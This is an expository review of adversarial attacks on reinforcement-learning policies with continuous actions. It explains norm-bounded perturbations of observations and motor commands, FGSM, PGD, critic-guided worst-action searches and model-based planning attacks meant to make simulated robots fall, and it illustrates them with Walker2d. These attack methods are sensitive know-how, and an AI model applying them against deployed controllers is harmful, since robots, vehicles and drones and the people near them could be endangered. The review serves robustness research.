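# Norm-bounded attacks on reinforcement-learning policies with continuous actions

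## What the attacker may change, and what a continuous action changes

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Training produces a policy, a function that takes a description of the current situation and returns an action. Most policies today are neural networks, and an attacker can often change a neural network's output a great deal by making a small, carefully chosen change to its input.

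An adversarial attack on a policy exploits that weakness. The attacker leaves the trained network alone and makes small changes to its inputs or output commands so that the system it controls begins to fail. In a norm-bounded attack, a fixed budget ε limits the size of each change. Researchers developed the basic methods on image classifiers, then applied them to policies that play video games by choosing from a short list of buttons. They later turned to policies whose actions are real numbers, such as motor torques, for which the attacker's problem is different.

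### A walking robot

A common test case is Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure that must walk forward without falling. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the software, describes it as seven body parts joined by six hinges. At every time step, the policy outputs an action consisting of six torques, one each for the thigh, leg and foot on each side. Each torque can take any value between −1 and 1, so the possible actions cannot all be listed.

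The state is the robot's physical situation: the position, angles and speeds of its parts. The observation is the set of readings the policy receives, here 17 numbers. After each action, the simulator gives a reward. Farama Foundation's *MO-Walker2D*, a variant that keeps the parts of the reward separate, recovers the ordinary reward by giving forward speed a weight of 1 and the control cost of the action a weight of 0.001. The reward therefore depends almost entirely on walking fast, and a fall lowers the total mainly by ending the episode, which prevents any further reward.

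The return is the sum of the rewards over time, usually with a discount factor γ slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks and defences, gives the standard definitions. A good policy π has a high expected return, and Q(s,a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following π from then on. Nobody knows Q exactly for a walking robot, so many training methods fit a second network, the critic, to estimate it. An attacker can also use the critic to estimate which torques would lower the robot's return most.

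### Changing the observation and changing the action

Throughout, the victim is a trained policy with fixed weights. The attacker acts at test time and, in most of this research, has a copy of the network and can compute its gradients (a "white-box" attack). *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) also makes the usual assumption that the attacker does not know the physics of the environment and cannot alter it directly.

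At each time step of an attack on the observation, the robot is in state s and the attacker picks a false observation ŝ within the permitted distance of s. The policy computes the torques π(ŝ), and the simulator applies them to the robot in its true state s to compute the next state. The perturbation can therefore harm the robot only through the action. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that steers by satellite positioning. An error in the coordinates does not move the car, but it may cause the car to drive into a wall. The effects on the robot's posture build up over time, but the perturbation does not, because the attacker starts each step from the true state with the full budget.

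In an attack on the action, the policy receives the correct s and computes the correct torques a = π(s), but the attacker replaces them with nearby torques before they reach the motors. Sun and colleagues point out that attacks on the action and on the observation both make the robot behave as though it followed some other policy. An attacker who changes the action can choose any torques within ε of a, whereas one who changes the observation can only get torques that the network produces for some nearby observation.

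Wu and colleagues also cover attacks outside this frame, which alter the reward or the model itself. Zhang and colleagues contrast their own setting with a separate literature on policies that must cope with altered physics, such as a heavier limb.

### Norm balls and the size of ε

A norm assigns a single size to a list of changes. The perturbation ball B_ε(s) is the set of all observations whose difference from s has size at most ε. Three norms are common, and they allow quite different changes to the robot's 17 readings.

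| Norm | Size of a change | Most that one reading can move | Each reading's share if all 17 move equally | Shape of the ball for two readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | Sum of the absolute changes | ε | ε/17, about 0.06ε | Diamond |
| ℓ2 | Square root of the sum of squared changes | ε | ε/√17, about 0.24ε | Disc |
| ℓ∞ | Largest absolute change | ε | ε | Square |

Under ℓ1, the attacker divides a total budget of ε among the sensors. An ℓ∞ limit lets the attacker change every sensor by up to ε at once; *Feature Squeezing* (2017), a paper on detecting manipulated images, describes this as the same constant limit in every dimension. For equal ε, the ℓ1 ball lies inside the ℓ2 ball, which lies inside the ℓ∞ ball, and the gap widens with the number of inputs. The straight-line distance from the centre of the ℓ∞ ball to a corner is ε√17, or about 4ε, for the robot's 17 inputs, and 100ε for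 an image of 10,000 pixels. A budget of 0.1 in ℓ2 is therefore not comparable to a budget of 0.1 in ℓ∞.

Most of the experiments use ℓ∞, which suits independent sensor error reasonably well. The original justification for it comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which tied ε to the precision of the instrument. A digital image with 8 bits per pixel discards everything below 1/255 of the range, so a classifier's output should not change in response to anything smaller than that.

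The units of the readings matter as much as the choice of norm. An error of 0.05 in a joint angle measured in radians is about three degrees, while an error of 0.05 in a joint speed may be far below the variation of a normal stride. Zhang and colleagues therefore apply the ℓ∞ limit to normalised readings in the robot tasks. If normalising means subtracting each reading's average and dividing by its standard deviation, as it usually does, ε = 0.05 allows an error of up to a twentieth of a standard deviation on every sensor. In physical units, the cube of allowed errors becomes a box with unequal sides, wider for readings that vary more.

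Even then, the budgets differ from task to task. Zhang and colleagues use 0.05 for Walker2d, 0.2 for a four-legged robot called Ant and 1.5 for Reacher, a simple robot arm. On standardised readings, 1.5 would not be a small error. Sun and colleagues use a much smaller budget to attack a policy for the video game Pong. With ε = 0.0002 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, they still push its score from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst. That budget is about a twentieth of one brightness level on an 8-bit screen. Such a screen could not display the change, so the attacker would have to insert it after the software had converted the pixels to finer numbers. To interpret a value of ε, readers therefore need to know how the inputs are scaled and where the change enters.

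### One large step or many small ones

At each time step, the attacker has to solve an optimisation problem, called the single-step problem, to find the worst observation in the ball. J(ŝ) denotes the quantity the attacker wants to increase, such as the loss of an image classifier or the distance between the policy's new torques and its original ones.

Goodfellow and colleagues started from the case where J is linear, with one weight wᵢ for each input. Moving input i by δᵢ then adds wᵢδᵢ to J. Under an ℓ∞ limit the best choice is plainly to move every input by the full ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. The gain is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or εmn for n inputs with an average absolute weight of m. So the damage grows with the number of inputs while no single input moves by more than ε. (Under ℓ1 the best choice would be to spend the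 whole allowance on the input with the largest absolute weight, and under ℓ2 to spread it in proportion to the weights.)

For a network, which is not linear, they used the gradient in place of the weights. The result is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM:

ŝ = s + ε · sign(∇J(s))

The fast gradient sign method requires one gradient computation. For logistic regression, a linear classifier, it finds the worst perturbation within the bound exactly. With ε = 0.25 on pixels between 0 and 1, it raised the error in telling handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. For a small neural network classifying all ten digits, the method is only approximate, but it still caused errors on 89.4% of the images. Random noise does far less damage because its components in harmful and harmless directions tend to cancel.

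Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

ŝₖ₊₁ = Π(ŝₖ + α · sign(∇J(ŝₖ)))

Here Π returns the point to the ball if the step has carried it outside. For an ℓ∞ ball this just means cutting each reading back to the range from sᵢ − ε to sᵢ + ε. (An attacker who wants to make J smaller subtracts the gradient term in both formulas.)

A network built from the usual piecewise linear units is linear only within small regions of its input space. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that normal images and their FGSM versions lie in different regions, with more boundaries between regions along the FGSM direction than along a random one. A gradient computed at the start can therefore be out of date well before the end of a full-sized step, which is the argument for taking many smaller steps. In *Towards Deep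 Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how much PGD's result depends on its starting point. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended in widely separated places, but their final losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack based on gradients alone would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss might exist. These results are a good reason to try PGD on a policy, but they come from image classifiers and do not establish that PGD finds the worst torques.

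One problem arises only when the attacker measures displacement. If J is the squared distance between π(ŝ) and π(s), it has its minimum, zero, at the true observation. Its gradient there is also zero, so FGSM started from that point leaves the observation unchanged. Zhang and colleagues had the same problem when they searched for the largest change in a policy's output, and one of their solutions was a gradient method with added random noise.

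### Flipping an action and displacing it

A policy for Pong typically computes a score for every button and presses the one with the highest score. A small perturbation shifts all the scores a little, but it affects the game only if another button's score becomes the highest. Zhang and colleagues express this with the total variation distance, which measures how much two probability distributions differ on a scale from 0 to 1. For a deep Q-network (DQN), the standard policy of this kind, the distance between the clean and the attacked choice is 0 if the top action is unchanged and 1 otherwise. The problem closely resembles image classification, with the original action as the correct label. Because the action either changes or does not, Zhang and colleagues can also report the share of steps at which no perturbation within the budget can change it.

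Counting how often the action changes is close to useless for the robot. Its policy is a continuous function, so almost any perturbation alters the output unless a torque is already at its limit or the network is flat around s. A knee torque that goes from 0.40 to 0.41 is a different action, but the robot keeps walking. If any change in action counted as success, random noise would succeed at nearly every step. Total variation distance has the same problem, because it is 1 for any two deterministic actions that differ at all. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by assuming a little Gaussian noise on each action. For small changes, the distance then grows in proportion to ‖π(s) − π(ŝ)‖₂, the straight-line distance between the two torque vectors.

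So an attack on a continuous policy succeeds by degrees, and someone has to decide what to measure. Distance between actions is cheap to compute and requires nothing beyond the policy. It is also a rough proxy. The same displacement may be harmless in mid-stride and fatal as the foot lands, and pushing a torque up may do damage where pushing it down does none. Lost return is what the attacker is really after, but it only becomes known at the end of an episode, or through a critic that may be wrong. (Flips are not all equally harmful either, but with a list of buttons the attacker can at least compare them one by one.)

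A perturbation can change a policy's action without doing much harm. Zhang and colleagues trained a Walker2d policy that averaged a reward of about 4,620 per episode. With ε = 0.05, random perturbations reduced this to 4,480, while the strongest attack tested reduced it to 914.

### The reachable action set

For a deterministic policy, everything the attacker can achieve at one step through the observation is contained in one set:

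A_ε(s) = { π(ŝ) : ŝ in B_ε(s) }

The reachable action set contains every action the policy can output for inputs in the perturbation ball. When the policy chooses from a list of buttons, the set has only a few actions, often just the original one. For a policy that outputs torques, it is a region around the original action, and the attacker's single-step problem is to choose a point in that region.

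The shape of the set of reachable actions is easy to work out if the policy is linear, π(s) = Ws + b. An ℓ2 ball becomes a filled ellipse for two torques and an ellipsoid for more. The half-lengths of its axes are ε times the singular values of W, the factors by which the matrix stretches or shrinks space in different directions. Each axis is a combination of torques, and the longer the axis, the further the attacker can shift that combination. An ℓ∞ ball becomes a parallelogram if there are two readings and two torques. With more readings, the polygon can gain more pairs of parallel sides, up to 34 sides for 17 readings. With three or more torques, the set is a solid with flat faces. All of these shapes are centred on the original action and convex, meaning that the straight line between any two reachable actions stays within the set. (The discussion of attacks that steer towards a chosen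 action includes a numerical example.) If the attacker changes the action directly, the set is a ball around a, and its shape doesn't depend on the policy.

Only some of this holds for neural networks. Sun and colleagues note that a continuous policy maps the ball, which is connected and compact, to a set that is also connected and compact. The reachable set is therefore in one piece, includes its own boundary and contains a worst action for any continuous measure of harm. For a single torque it is an interval, but for two or more torques it is generally not convex. For example, a very small network can map one reading x between −1 and 1 to the two torques x and |x|. The reachable set is then V-shaped, so the attacker can produce (−1, 1) and (1, 1) but not their midpoint, (0, 1). For real networks the set has no simple formula, and a gradient search may stop at an action that is only locally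 optimal.

### Deterministic and Gaussian policies

All of this assumes that the policy gives one action for each observation. Some training methods produce such deterministic policies, the best known being deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). Others, including the widely used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), train a stochastic policy, which outputs a probability distribution and draws the action from it. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of a tutorial on reinforcement learning, lists the two most common kinds as categorical policies, which give a probability to each action on a list, and diagonal Gaussian policies, which are for continuous actions. For the robot, a diagonal Gaussian policy has a mean torque for each hinge and adds independent normal noise to it, with a variance for each torque. During training, the noise makes the robot try different actions.

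An attacker who alters the observation of such a policy picks a distribution, and chance then picks the torques. There is no set of reachable actions in the earlier sense, since a normal distribution gives every torque some positive density. What the attacker can move is the distribution's parameters. In the PPO agents of Zhang and colleagues the covariance Σ, which holds the variances, does not depend on the state, so only the mean μ(ŝ) moves. The KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, then reduces to

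½ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s)),

or half the squared displacement of the mean, measured in units of the noise. Moving one torque's mean by 0.1 counts for 0.5 if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and for 0.02 if it has a standard deviation of 0.5.

In practice, many agents stop adding noise after training and take the mean action. In their robot experiments, Sun and colleagues trained the victims with PPO, had them act deterministically at test time, and attacked them with the deterministic version of their method. For such an agent, the reachable action set is again well defined, as the image of the ball under μ. Results for "a PPO agent" may therefore concern either a stochastic or a deterministic policy, and the reader has to check whether the agent sampled its actions during the test.

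## From a finite list of actions to continuous control, 2017 to 2020

The first attacks on trained policies used an objective from image classification, in which the attacker tries to make the network pick a different item from a list. A walking robot's actions are continuous, so there is no list to pick from. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers replaced that objective with two others, one based on the return that a critic predicts for an action and the other on the physical state the robot ends up in.

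### Attacks on Atari players

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) attacked policies for the Atari games Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They describe their work as the first to present adversarial examples to a reinforcement-learning agent at test time. Each policy received the last four screens as greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels, a total of 28,224 numbers between 0 and 1, and returned a weight for each possible action.

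The attack treats the policy's own favourite action, a*, as the correct label. This assumes that the policy plays well. The loss is the cross-entropy between the policy's output and a distribution that puts all its weight on a*, which comes down to

J(ŝ) = −log π(a*|ŝ).

Raising J lowers the probability of a*. Two of the training methods Huang and colleagues tested, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), produce policies that output probabilities, so the loss applies directly. A DQN policy instead picks the action with the highest Q-value. A tiny change to the image very rarely alters that choice, so the gradient of the loss is zero at almost every input. To get a useful gradient, they converted the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax, which gives action i a probability proportional to exp(Qᵢ). They used these probabilities only to compute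 the perturbation, and the agent still chose the action with the highest Q-value.

They then approximated the loss J as linear around the true observation s and worked out the best perturbation under each norm. Here g is the gradient of J at s, and d is the number of inputs.

| Limit on the perturbation | Best perturbation for the linearised loss | Budget for ε = 0.001 and d = 28,224 |
|---|---|---|
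| ℓ∞ norm at most ε | ε · sign(g) | 0.001 |
| ℓ2 norm at most ε√d | ε√d · g/‖g‖₂ | 0.168 |
| ℓ1 norm at most εd | Push the pixels with the largest gradients to black or white until the budget runs out | 28.2 |

An ℓ∞ budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level on an 8-bit screen, but in many cases it cut the agent's score by half or more. Scores fell most for DQN policies, especially under ℓ∞ perturbations in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

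For a given ε, the ℓ1 attack did the most damage, by changing a few pixels a lot. In one Pong example, the best ℓ1 perturbation added a fake ball below the real one, and the policy missed the real ball. But the comparison favours ℓ1, because the ℓ1 attacker had the largest set of perturbations to choose from. Huang and colleagues set the ℓ2 and ℓ1 budgets to the corresponding norms of a vector with ε in every position, so every perturbation within the ℓ∞ limit is also within the ℓ2 limit, and every one within the ℓ2 limit is also within the ℓ1 limit.

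The attacker did not always need the victim's network. Huang and colleagues also computed perturbations on a separately trained policy for the same game and applied them to the victim. These did less damage, and less again if a different algorithm had trained the substitute, but in most games they still lowered the score significantly. (The samples were small: at most three policies for each game and algorithm, and in some cases only one.)

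### Why the Atari loss does not carry over

In Pong, the probabilities of the actions add up to one, so if the attacker lowers the probability of the best action, the total probability of the others rises. Once another action becomes the most probable, a policy that picks the most probable action switches to it. The loss therefore tracks a change of action, which matters in the game.

A deterministic policy for Walker2d outputs six torques and no probabilities. If we treated it as putting all its probability on a single torque vector, the loss would treat every change of torque alike, which is the same defect that total variation distance has. The softmax doesn't help either, because it requires a score for every possible action and the policy network doesn't compute scores for actions. Dividing each torque into 11 levels would make the list of actions finite, but the list would have 11⁶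 combinations, or about 1.8 million.

A Gaussian policy does assign a probability density to the original action, so an attacker can try to make that action less likely. But if the covariance does not depend on the state and a* is the original mean, the loss is, up to a constant, the scaled squared distance that Zhang and colleagues later obtained from the KL divergence. Making the original action less likely then amounts to moving the mean away from it. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the attacker shifts the mean knee torque from 0.40 to 0.60. The density at 0.40 falls by a factor of about 7, yet 0.60 may be a good torque at that moment. A shift to 0.20 gets the same score, regardless of its effect on the robot.

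The attacker therefore needs some way of ranking the possible torques by the harm they do.

### A worst action, defined by the critic

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017) used the critic to rank actions. They defined the worst action in a state as the one with the lowest Q-value, and an attack as any perturbation that makes that action more likely.

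Pattanaik and colleagues considered targeting the worst action an improvement even for a finite list of actions. If three buttons have Q-values of 10, 9 and 0, an attack that only suppresses the first may switch the policy to the second, which is almost as good. They therefore reverse the loss and minimise −log π(a_w|ŝ), where a_w is the worst action. They prove that this maximises the probability of a_w, which follows directly because the logarithm is an increasing function. However, maximising this probability doesn't guarantee that the policy will take a_w. If the budget allows the attacker to raise a_w from 1% to 20% while the best action stays at 60%, a policy that picks the most probable action will still choose the best one. Their practical search, described below, avoids this problem by checking which action the policy takes.

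They also criticised concurrent work on continuous control for minimising the squared size of the action, because the smallest action may not be the most harmful. This objective pushes a robot towards weak torques, which are sometimes the right ones.

The idea extends naturally to DDPG, which trains a critic alongside its deterministic policy. The worst torque vector in the whole range is probably out of reach with a small perturbation, but the attacker has no need to find it. It is enough to score the torques that the policy produces for nearby observations:

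minimise Q(s, π(ŝ)) over all ŝ in B_ε(s).

The attacker wants the action in the reachable set with the lowest predicted return. In the formula, the policy receives the false observation ŝ, but the critic must receive the true state s, because the torques act on the robot in its true state.

### The gradient through critic and policy

Let P be the matrix of partial derivatives of the policy at ŝ. For Walker2d it has six rows and 17 columns, and each entry gives the rate at which one torque changes with one reading. A small change δ in the observation changes the torques by approximately Pδ. The critic's estimate then changes by the sum, over the six torques, of each torque's change times the slope of Q in that torque. The chain rule combines the two:

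∇_ŝ Q(s, π(ŝ)) = Pᵀ ∇_a Q(s, a), evaluated at a = π(ŝ).

The factor ∇_a Q holds six numbers, one for each torque, which measure how the predicted return changes with each torque. Multiplying by Pᵀ converts them into 17 numbers, one for each sensor. The formula has no term for the robot's physics because the critic has already learned how the physics affects the return.

A small example shows what this adds to distance. Take two torques, a hip and a knee, and two readings. Suppose Q rises by 3 for each unit of hip torque and falls by 1 for each unit of knee torque. The hip responds to the two readings at rates of 0.5 and 2, and the knee at rates of 1 and −1. The gradient is then

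- 0.5 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 0.5 for the first reading,
- 2 × 3 + (−1) × (−1) = 7 for the second.

With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, the attacker lowers both readings by 0.05. The hip torque falls by 0.125, the knee torque stays the same and the predicted return drops by 0.375. Raising both readings by 0.05 would displace the torques equally far but increase the predicted return by 0.375. An attacker who measured only displacement could not tell the two perturbations apart.

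The attack's gradient can vanish at the starting point, ŝ = s. DDPG trains the policy to choose the action with the highest Q. If training has succeeded and no torque is at its limit, ∇_a Q is zero at the original action, which makes the whole gradient zero. Real policies are not exactly optimal, but the closer a policy comes to maximizing its critic's Q, the less an attacker can learn from a gradient taken at the true observation. A random first step solves the problem, much as it does for distance.

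Pattanaik and colleagues give a slightly different gradient, with an extra term ∂Q/∂s. Their gradient is correct if the critic also receives the false observation. The extra term measures how much worse off the robot would be if it were actually in the false state, which is separate from how the torques affect it in its true state. For a well-trained policy, this term can dominate the gradient because the part that runs through the action is close to zero. An upright robot whose sensors falsely indicate a stumble may well respond with torques that topple it, but this is not guaranteed.

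The same difficulty arises for PPO, which trains an estimate V(s) of a state's value but no Q. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) applied FGSM to PPO agents for Walker2d and Humanoid, a simulated human figure, by minimising V at the false observation. According to the paper, a lower value does not necessarily lead the policy to a worse action, but the method worked quite well in practice. It was the most effective attack tested on Humanoid. On Walker2d, one of the universal perturbations, which are computed in advance and reused at every step, reduced the return more once ε reached 0.12.

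### The search and its results

Pattanaik and colleagues' main method computes one gradient at the true observation, normalises it to length one, and tries a series of random distances along that line, instead of taking many small gradient steps and accepting the result. For each candidate, the attacker runs the policy to get an action and uses the critic to evaluate that action in the true state. The attacker then chooses the candidate with the lowest value. Because this scoring uses the correct quantity, Q(s, π(ŝ)), the extra term in the gradient can produce useless candidates but cannot make a harmless one look harmful.

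They compared the line search with random noise scored in the same way, with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and with Huang and colleagues' attack. They tested the attacks on agents trained with a variant of DQN in Cart-pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and Mountain Car, where it drives an underpowered car up a hill. The line search reduced the reward most, followed by random noise. Huang and colleagues' attack and SGD both reduced it less than random noise did.

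Surprisingly, random noise beat gradient descent, probably because the sampling methods kept the worst candidate they had seen, while SGD kept the point where it stopped. These tasks also have only four and two readings, so a modest number of random samples covers the ball fairly well. Neither advantage would necessarily hold for a robot with 17 readings, let alone for an image.

Pattanaik and colleagues compared attacks only on agents that choose from a list of actions. For DDPG, they tested whether training against the attack helps. They retrained policies for two simulated robots, Hopper and Half Cheetah, under perturbations of size 0.03 and 0.05 on observations scaled from 0 to 1. When they then varied the simulation's physical parameters, the retrained agents earned higher returns than ordinary DDPG agents trained for equally long. This is evidence that the attack is useful in training,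 but the experiment doesn't measure how much return a DDPG robot loses under attack. The paper's lasting contribution to continuous control is therefore the attack's objective rather than this experiment.

Later attacks kept the objective and replaced the critic. Pattanaik and colleagues had assumed that training brings Q close to its optimal values, but a critic learns mostly from actions the policy tried, so it may be inaccurate for the actions the policy normally avoids, which are the ones the attacker needs to evaluate. An attacker who copies the network from a deployed robot may not find a critic there, since the robot does not need one to operate. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues trained a separate critic for the attack, a method known as Robust SARSA.

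### Planning several steps ahead

Even a perfect critic's Q(s,a) assumes that the robot receives correct observations after action a. An attacker who minimises Q(s,a) at each step therefore accounts for the later consequences of one bad action, but not for later perturbations. Such an attack can miss a perturbation that does little harm alone but allows another to make the robot fall two steps later.

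Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had already tried planning against agents that play video games. Their "enchanting attack" steers the agent towards a chosen target state. The attacker uses a learned model to predict where sequences of actions would lead, and refines them until one ends close to the target. It then perturbs the current image to make the policy take the first action of that sequence, and plans again from the next state in case the perturbation failed. Pattanaik and colleagues thought this roundabout, because the agent's value function already contains information about the worst actions. Using the value function does take less computation, but Q does not account for later perturbations.

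With torques, choosing the actions first creates a new problem because the planned torques may lie outside the reachable action set. Planning the perturbations instead, and computing the torques from the policy, ensures that the policy would produce every action in the plan.

Weng, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control*, proposed what they call the first two-step attack based on learned dynamics. The first step is ordinary supervised learning, in which they train a model f to predict the next state from the current state and action. In the second step, they use the model to find perturbations that drive the agent towards a harmful state. *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up co-written by Weng about teams of cooperating agents, gives the usual loss for the model,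 which is the sum of ‖f(s_t, a_t) − s_{t+1}‖² over recorded transitions.

For a plan of T steps from the true state s, the optimisation can take the following form, where x₁ to x_T are predicted states, δ₀ to δ_{T−1} are the perturbations, s_fail is the harmful state and d is a distance:

minimise d(x₁, s_fail) + … + d(x_T, s_fail)

subject to, at every step k,

- x₀ = s and x_{k+1} = f(x_k, a_k), so the model generates the trajectory;
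- a_k = π(x_k + δ_k), so the victim chooses the torques;
- ‖δ_k‖ ≤ ε, the budget;
- ℓ ≤ x_k + δ_k ≤ u, which keeps every false reading within the sensor's possible range.

Pham and colleagues state this problem for T = 1 and a single victim, and solve it with PGD, starting from a random corner of the ball. An attacker who alters the torques directly can plan in the same way, setting a_k = π(x_k) + δ_k while limiting the size of δ_k and keeping each torque between −1 and 1. *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) develops attacks of this kind.

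The gradient again comes from applying the chain rule, this time over time steps. F_s and F_a are the derivatives of the model with respect to the state and the action. The first perturbation changes the first predicted state by F_aPδ₀. That change carries over into the second predicted state, multiplied by F_s + F_aP. F_s represents the robot's own motion, and F_aP represents the policy's reaction to it. A policy that walks well tends to shrink small deviations, so the attacker has to keep adding to them faster than the policy corrects them. Planning helps because the attacker can use the model to find which early perturbation the later ones will amplify.

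Weng and colleagues tested their attack on the Cartpole, Fish, Walker and Humanoid tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They report that the attack was much more effective and efficient at reducing performance and driving agents into unsafe states than baselines that use no model of the dynamics.

Planning did less well in a later comparison. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020) describes a small experiment with a "compounding" attack on MuJoCo agents. The attacker uses a learned model to simulate several undisturbed steps, then looks for a perturbation of the current observation that makes the simulated trajectory end as far as possible from the undisturbed final state. This attack was about as strong as one that only pushes the current action away from the original. The agents had been robustly trained, and the experimenters thought both the model and the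 attack could be tuned further, so the result is weak evidence of how strong a planning attack could be, though it suggests that looking ahead does not automatically make an attack stronger.

### What an imperfect model costs the attacker

A plan is only as good as the predicted trajectory. Suppose the model is off by at most e at each step, and that, with the policy reacting, it magnifies an existing error by at most a factor L. After T steps the predicted state may be wrong by as much as

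e (1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)).

With e = 0.01 and L = 1.2, the bound is 0.01 after one step, 0.26 after ten and about 1.9 after twenty. If L is 0.9, the bound never exceeds 0.1. Long plans are therefore more reliable while the robot is stable than once it begins to topple, which is the phase the attacker cares about. Contact with the ground adds to the error, because a foot that lands slightly earlier than predicted can send the real robot along a different path.

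Optimisation also introduces bias, because the attacker searches for perturbations that the model predicts will cause a fall, and some of those predictions will be wrong. Data from ordinary walking contain few falls to correct the model. Pham and colleagues partly addressed this by recording transitions under both the trained policy and a random one, so that the model would not fit only the trained policy's behaviour. Lin and colleagues replanned from the true state at every step, which stops old errors from accumulating, though each new plan still depends on the same model.

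Experiments suggest that an attacker can sometimes succeed with a crude model. Pham and colleagues attacked Ant, a four-legged robot whose joints several agents control together. Under both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 budgets, a model trained for one pass on 200,000 samples produced an attack about as strong as those from models trained on a million samples, even for 100 passes. But their attack predicts only one step ahead, so errors don't compound. A crude model can predict which way a torque will push the robot over the next instant, though it may be far too crude for planning twenty steps ahead.

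The attacker must also choose s_fail, and the model doesn't help with that choice. Even with an obvious choice, such as a robot lying on its back, a small reduction in the distance to that state may not bring an upright robot any closer to falling, and the distance depends on how one weights angles against speeds. Pham and colleagues proposed a method that needs no expert knowledge, which is to find the recorded transition with the lowest reward and aim for the state it led to. In their MuJoCo tasks, this method matched or beat failure states chosen by experts. In one run on Ant, their attack flipped the robot after 440 steps, while the model-free attacks they tried on the same agent failed.

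In autonomous driving, *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns* (2021) also presents an attack with a target state, using a dynamical model to steer the victim towards it. In *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the attacker pursues a target state by changing the dynamics of the environment, without falsifying observations. The attacker tries to turn a Hopper over and measures success by the ℓ2 distance between the state reached and the target.

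## Norm limits on the action itself, 2019 to 2021

An attacker who can change the motor commands does not have to search for an observation that makes the network produce bad torques. The attacker adds a bounded change δ to the policy's own action a:

a' = a + δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

*ASGARD* (2026), a paper on protecting drones, mentions that an attacker could do this with a software exploit that alters the action commands held in a drone's program data. The same formula describes unintended errors, such as those caused by a worn motor or a gust of wind, and some work on it aims to make policies tolerate them.

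### What counts as a small change of action

Sun and colleagues define the action ball B_ε(a) as the set of all actions within ε of a, in the same way as the perturbation ball for observations. For the walking robot and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1, the ball is a six-dimensional cube in which every torque can shift by up to 0.1, a twentieth of its range. The torques all run from −1 to 1, so they need no normalising. The cube is cut off at the ends of that range, so a torque of 0.95 can rise by only 0.05.

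A norm ball requires a distance between actions, and a list of buttons has no natural one. In Pong, replacing "up" with "down" is not a larger or smaller change than replacing "up" with "stay". Numbering the buttons and subtracting would give distances, but they would depend on the numbering. If every two different buttons are at distance 1, a budget below 1 rules out every change and a budget of 1 allows them all. A researcher can still limit how often the attacker interferes or how far the attacker shifts the probabilities of the buttons. Sun and colleagues use the second kind of limit to define action attacks on stochastic policies.

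The single-step problem is easier for torques than for observations. If the critic is roughly linear over the ball, the worst perturbation under an ℓ∞ limit is δ = −ε · sign(∇_a Q). The formula omits the matrix P, the policy's response to its readings, because the attacker changes the torques directly. In the earlier example, the predicted return rises by 3 for each unit of hip torque and falls by 1 for each unit of knee torque. With ε = 0.05 on the torques, the attacker lowers the hip torque by 0.05 and raises the knee torque by 0.05, and the predicted return drops by 0.2.

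### Replacing an action or mixing it

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, defined two kinds of interference, both controlled by a number α between 0 and 1. In the first, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability α. If π̄ is the adversary's policy, the robot follows the combined policy

π_mix(a|s) = (1 − α) π(a|s) + α π̄(a|s).

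In the second, the adversary interferes at every step, and the motors receive a weighted average of the agent's action a and the adversary's action ā:

a' = (1 − α) a + α ā.

In both cases, the policy's value is its return against the worst possible adversary. Tessler and colleagues compare the first case to someone suddenly pushing the robot, and the second to a constant force, such as the extra weight when a robot is heavier than expected.

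Only the second kind requires actions that can be averaged. It is close to a norm limit, but the possible actions do not quite form a ball around a. With α = 0.1 and torques between −1 and 1, an intended torque of 0.4 can become anything from 0.26 to 0.46, and an intended torque of 1 can become anything from 0.8 to 1. Each interval has width 0.2 and is centred on 0.9a, so the adversary can pull a strong torque further towards zero than it can push it away from zero. Every mixed action stays within the motors' range, so none needs clipping.

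The first kind does not limit the size of a change and would work equally well for discrete actions. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) relates this kind to limits on total variation distance. For a deterministic policy, the two are equivalent, because a distribution is within distance α of the original action exactly when it gives that action a probability of at least 1 − α.

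The two kinds also call for different defences. Tessler and colleagues prove that some deterministic policy is always optimal under replacement, while under mixing the agent may do better by acting at random. When the adversary replaces the action, the agent's own choice has no effect on the harm done at that step, so unpredictability doesn't help. Under mixing, the adversary can tailor ā to a predictable a. Suppose α is ½ and the reward is the square of the final torque. The adversary can cancel any torque a deterministic agent picks by choosing its opposite, so the reward is zero. If the agent instead picks −1 or 1 by coin toss, and the adversary must choose without seeing the result, the average reward is at least ¼.

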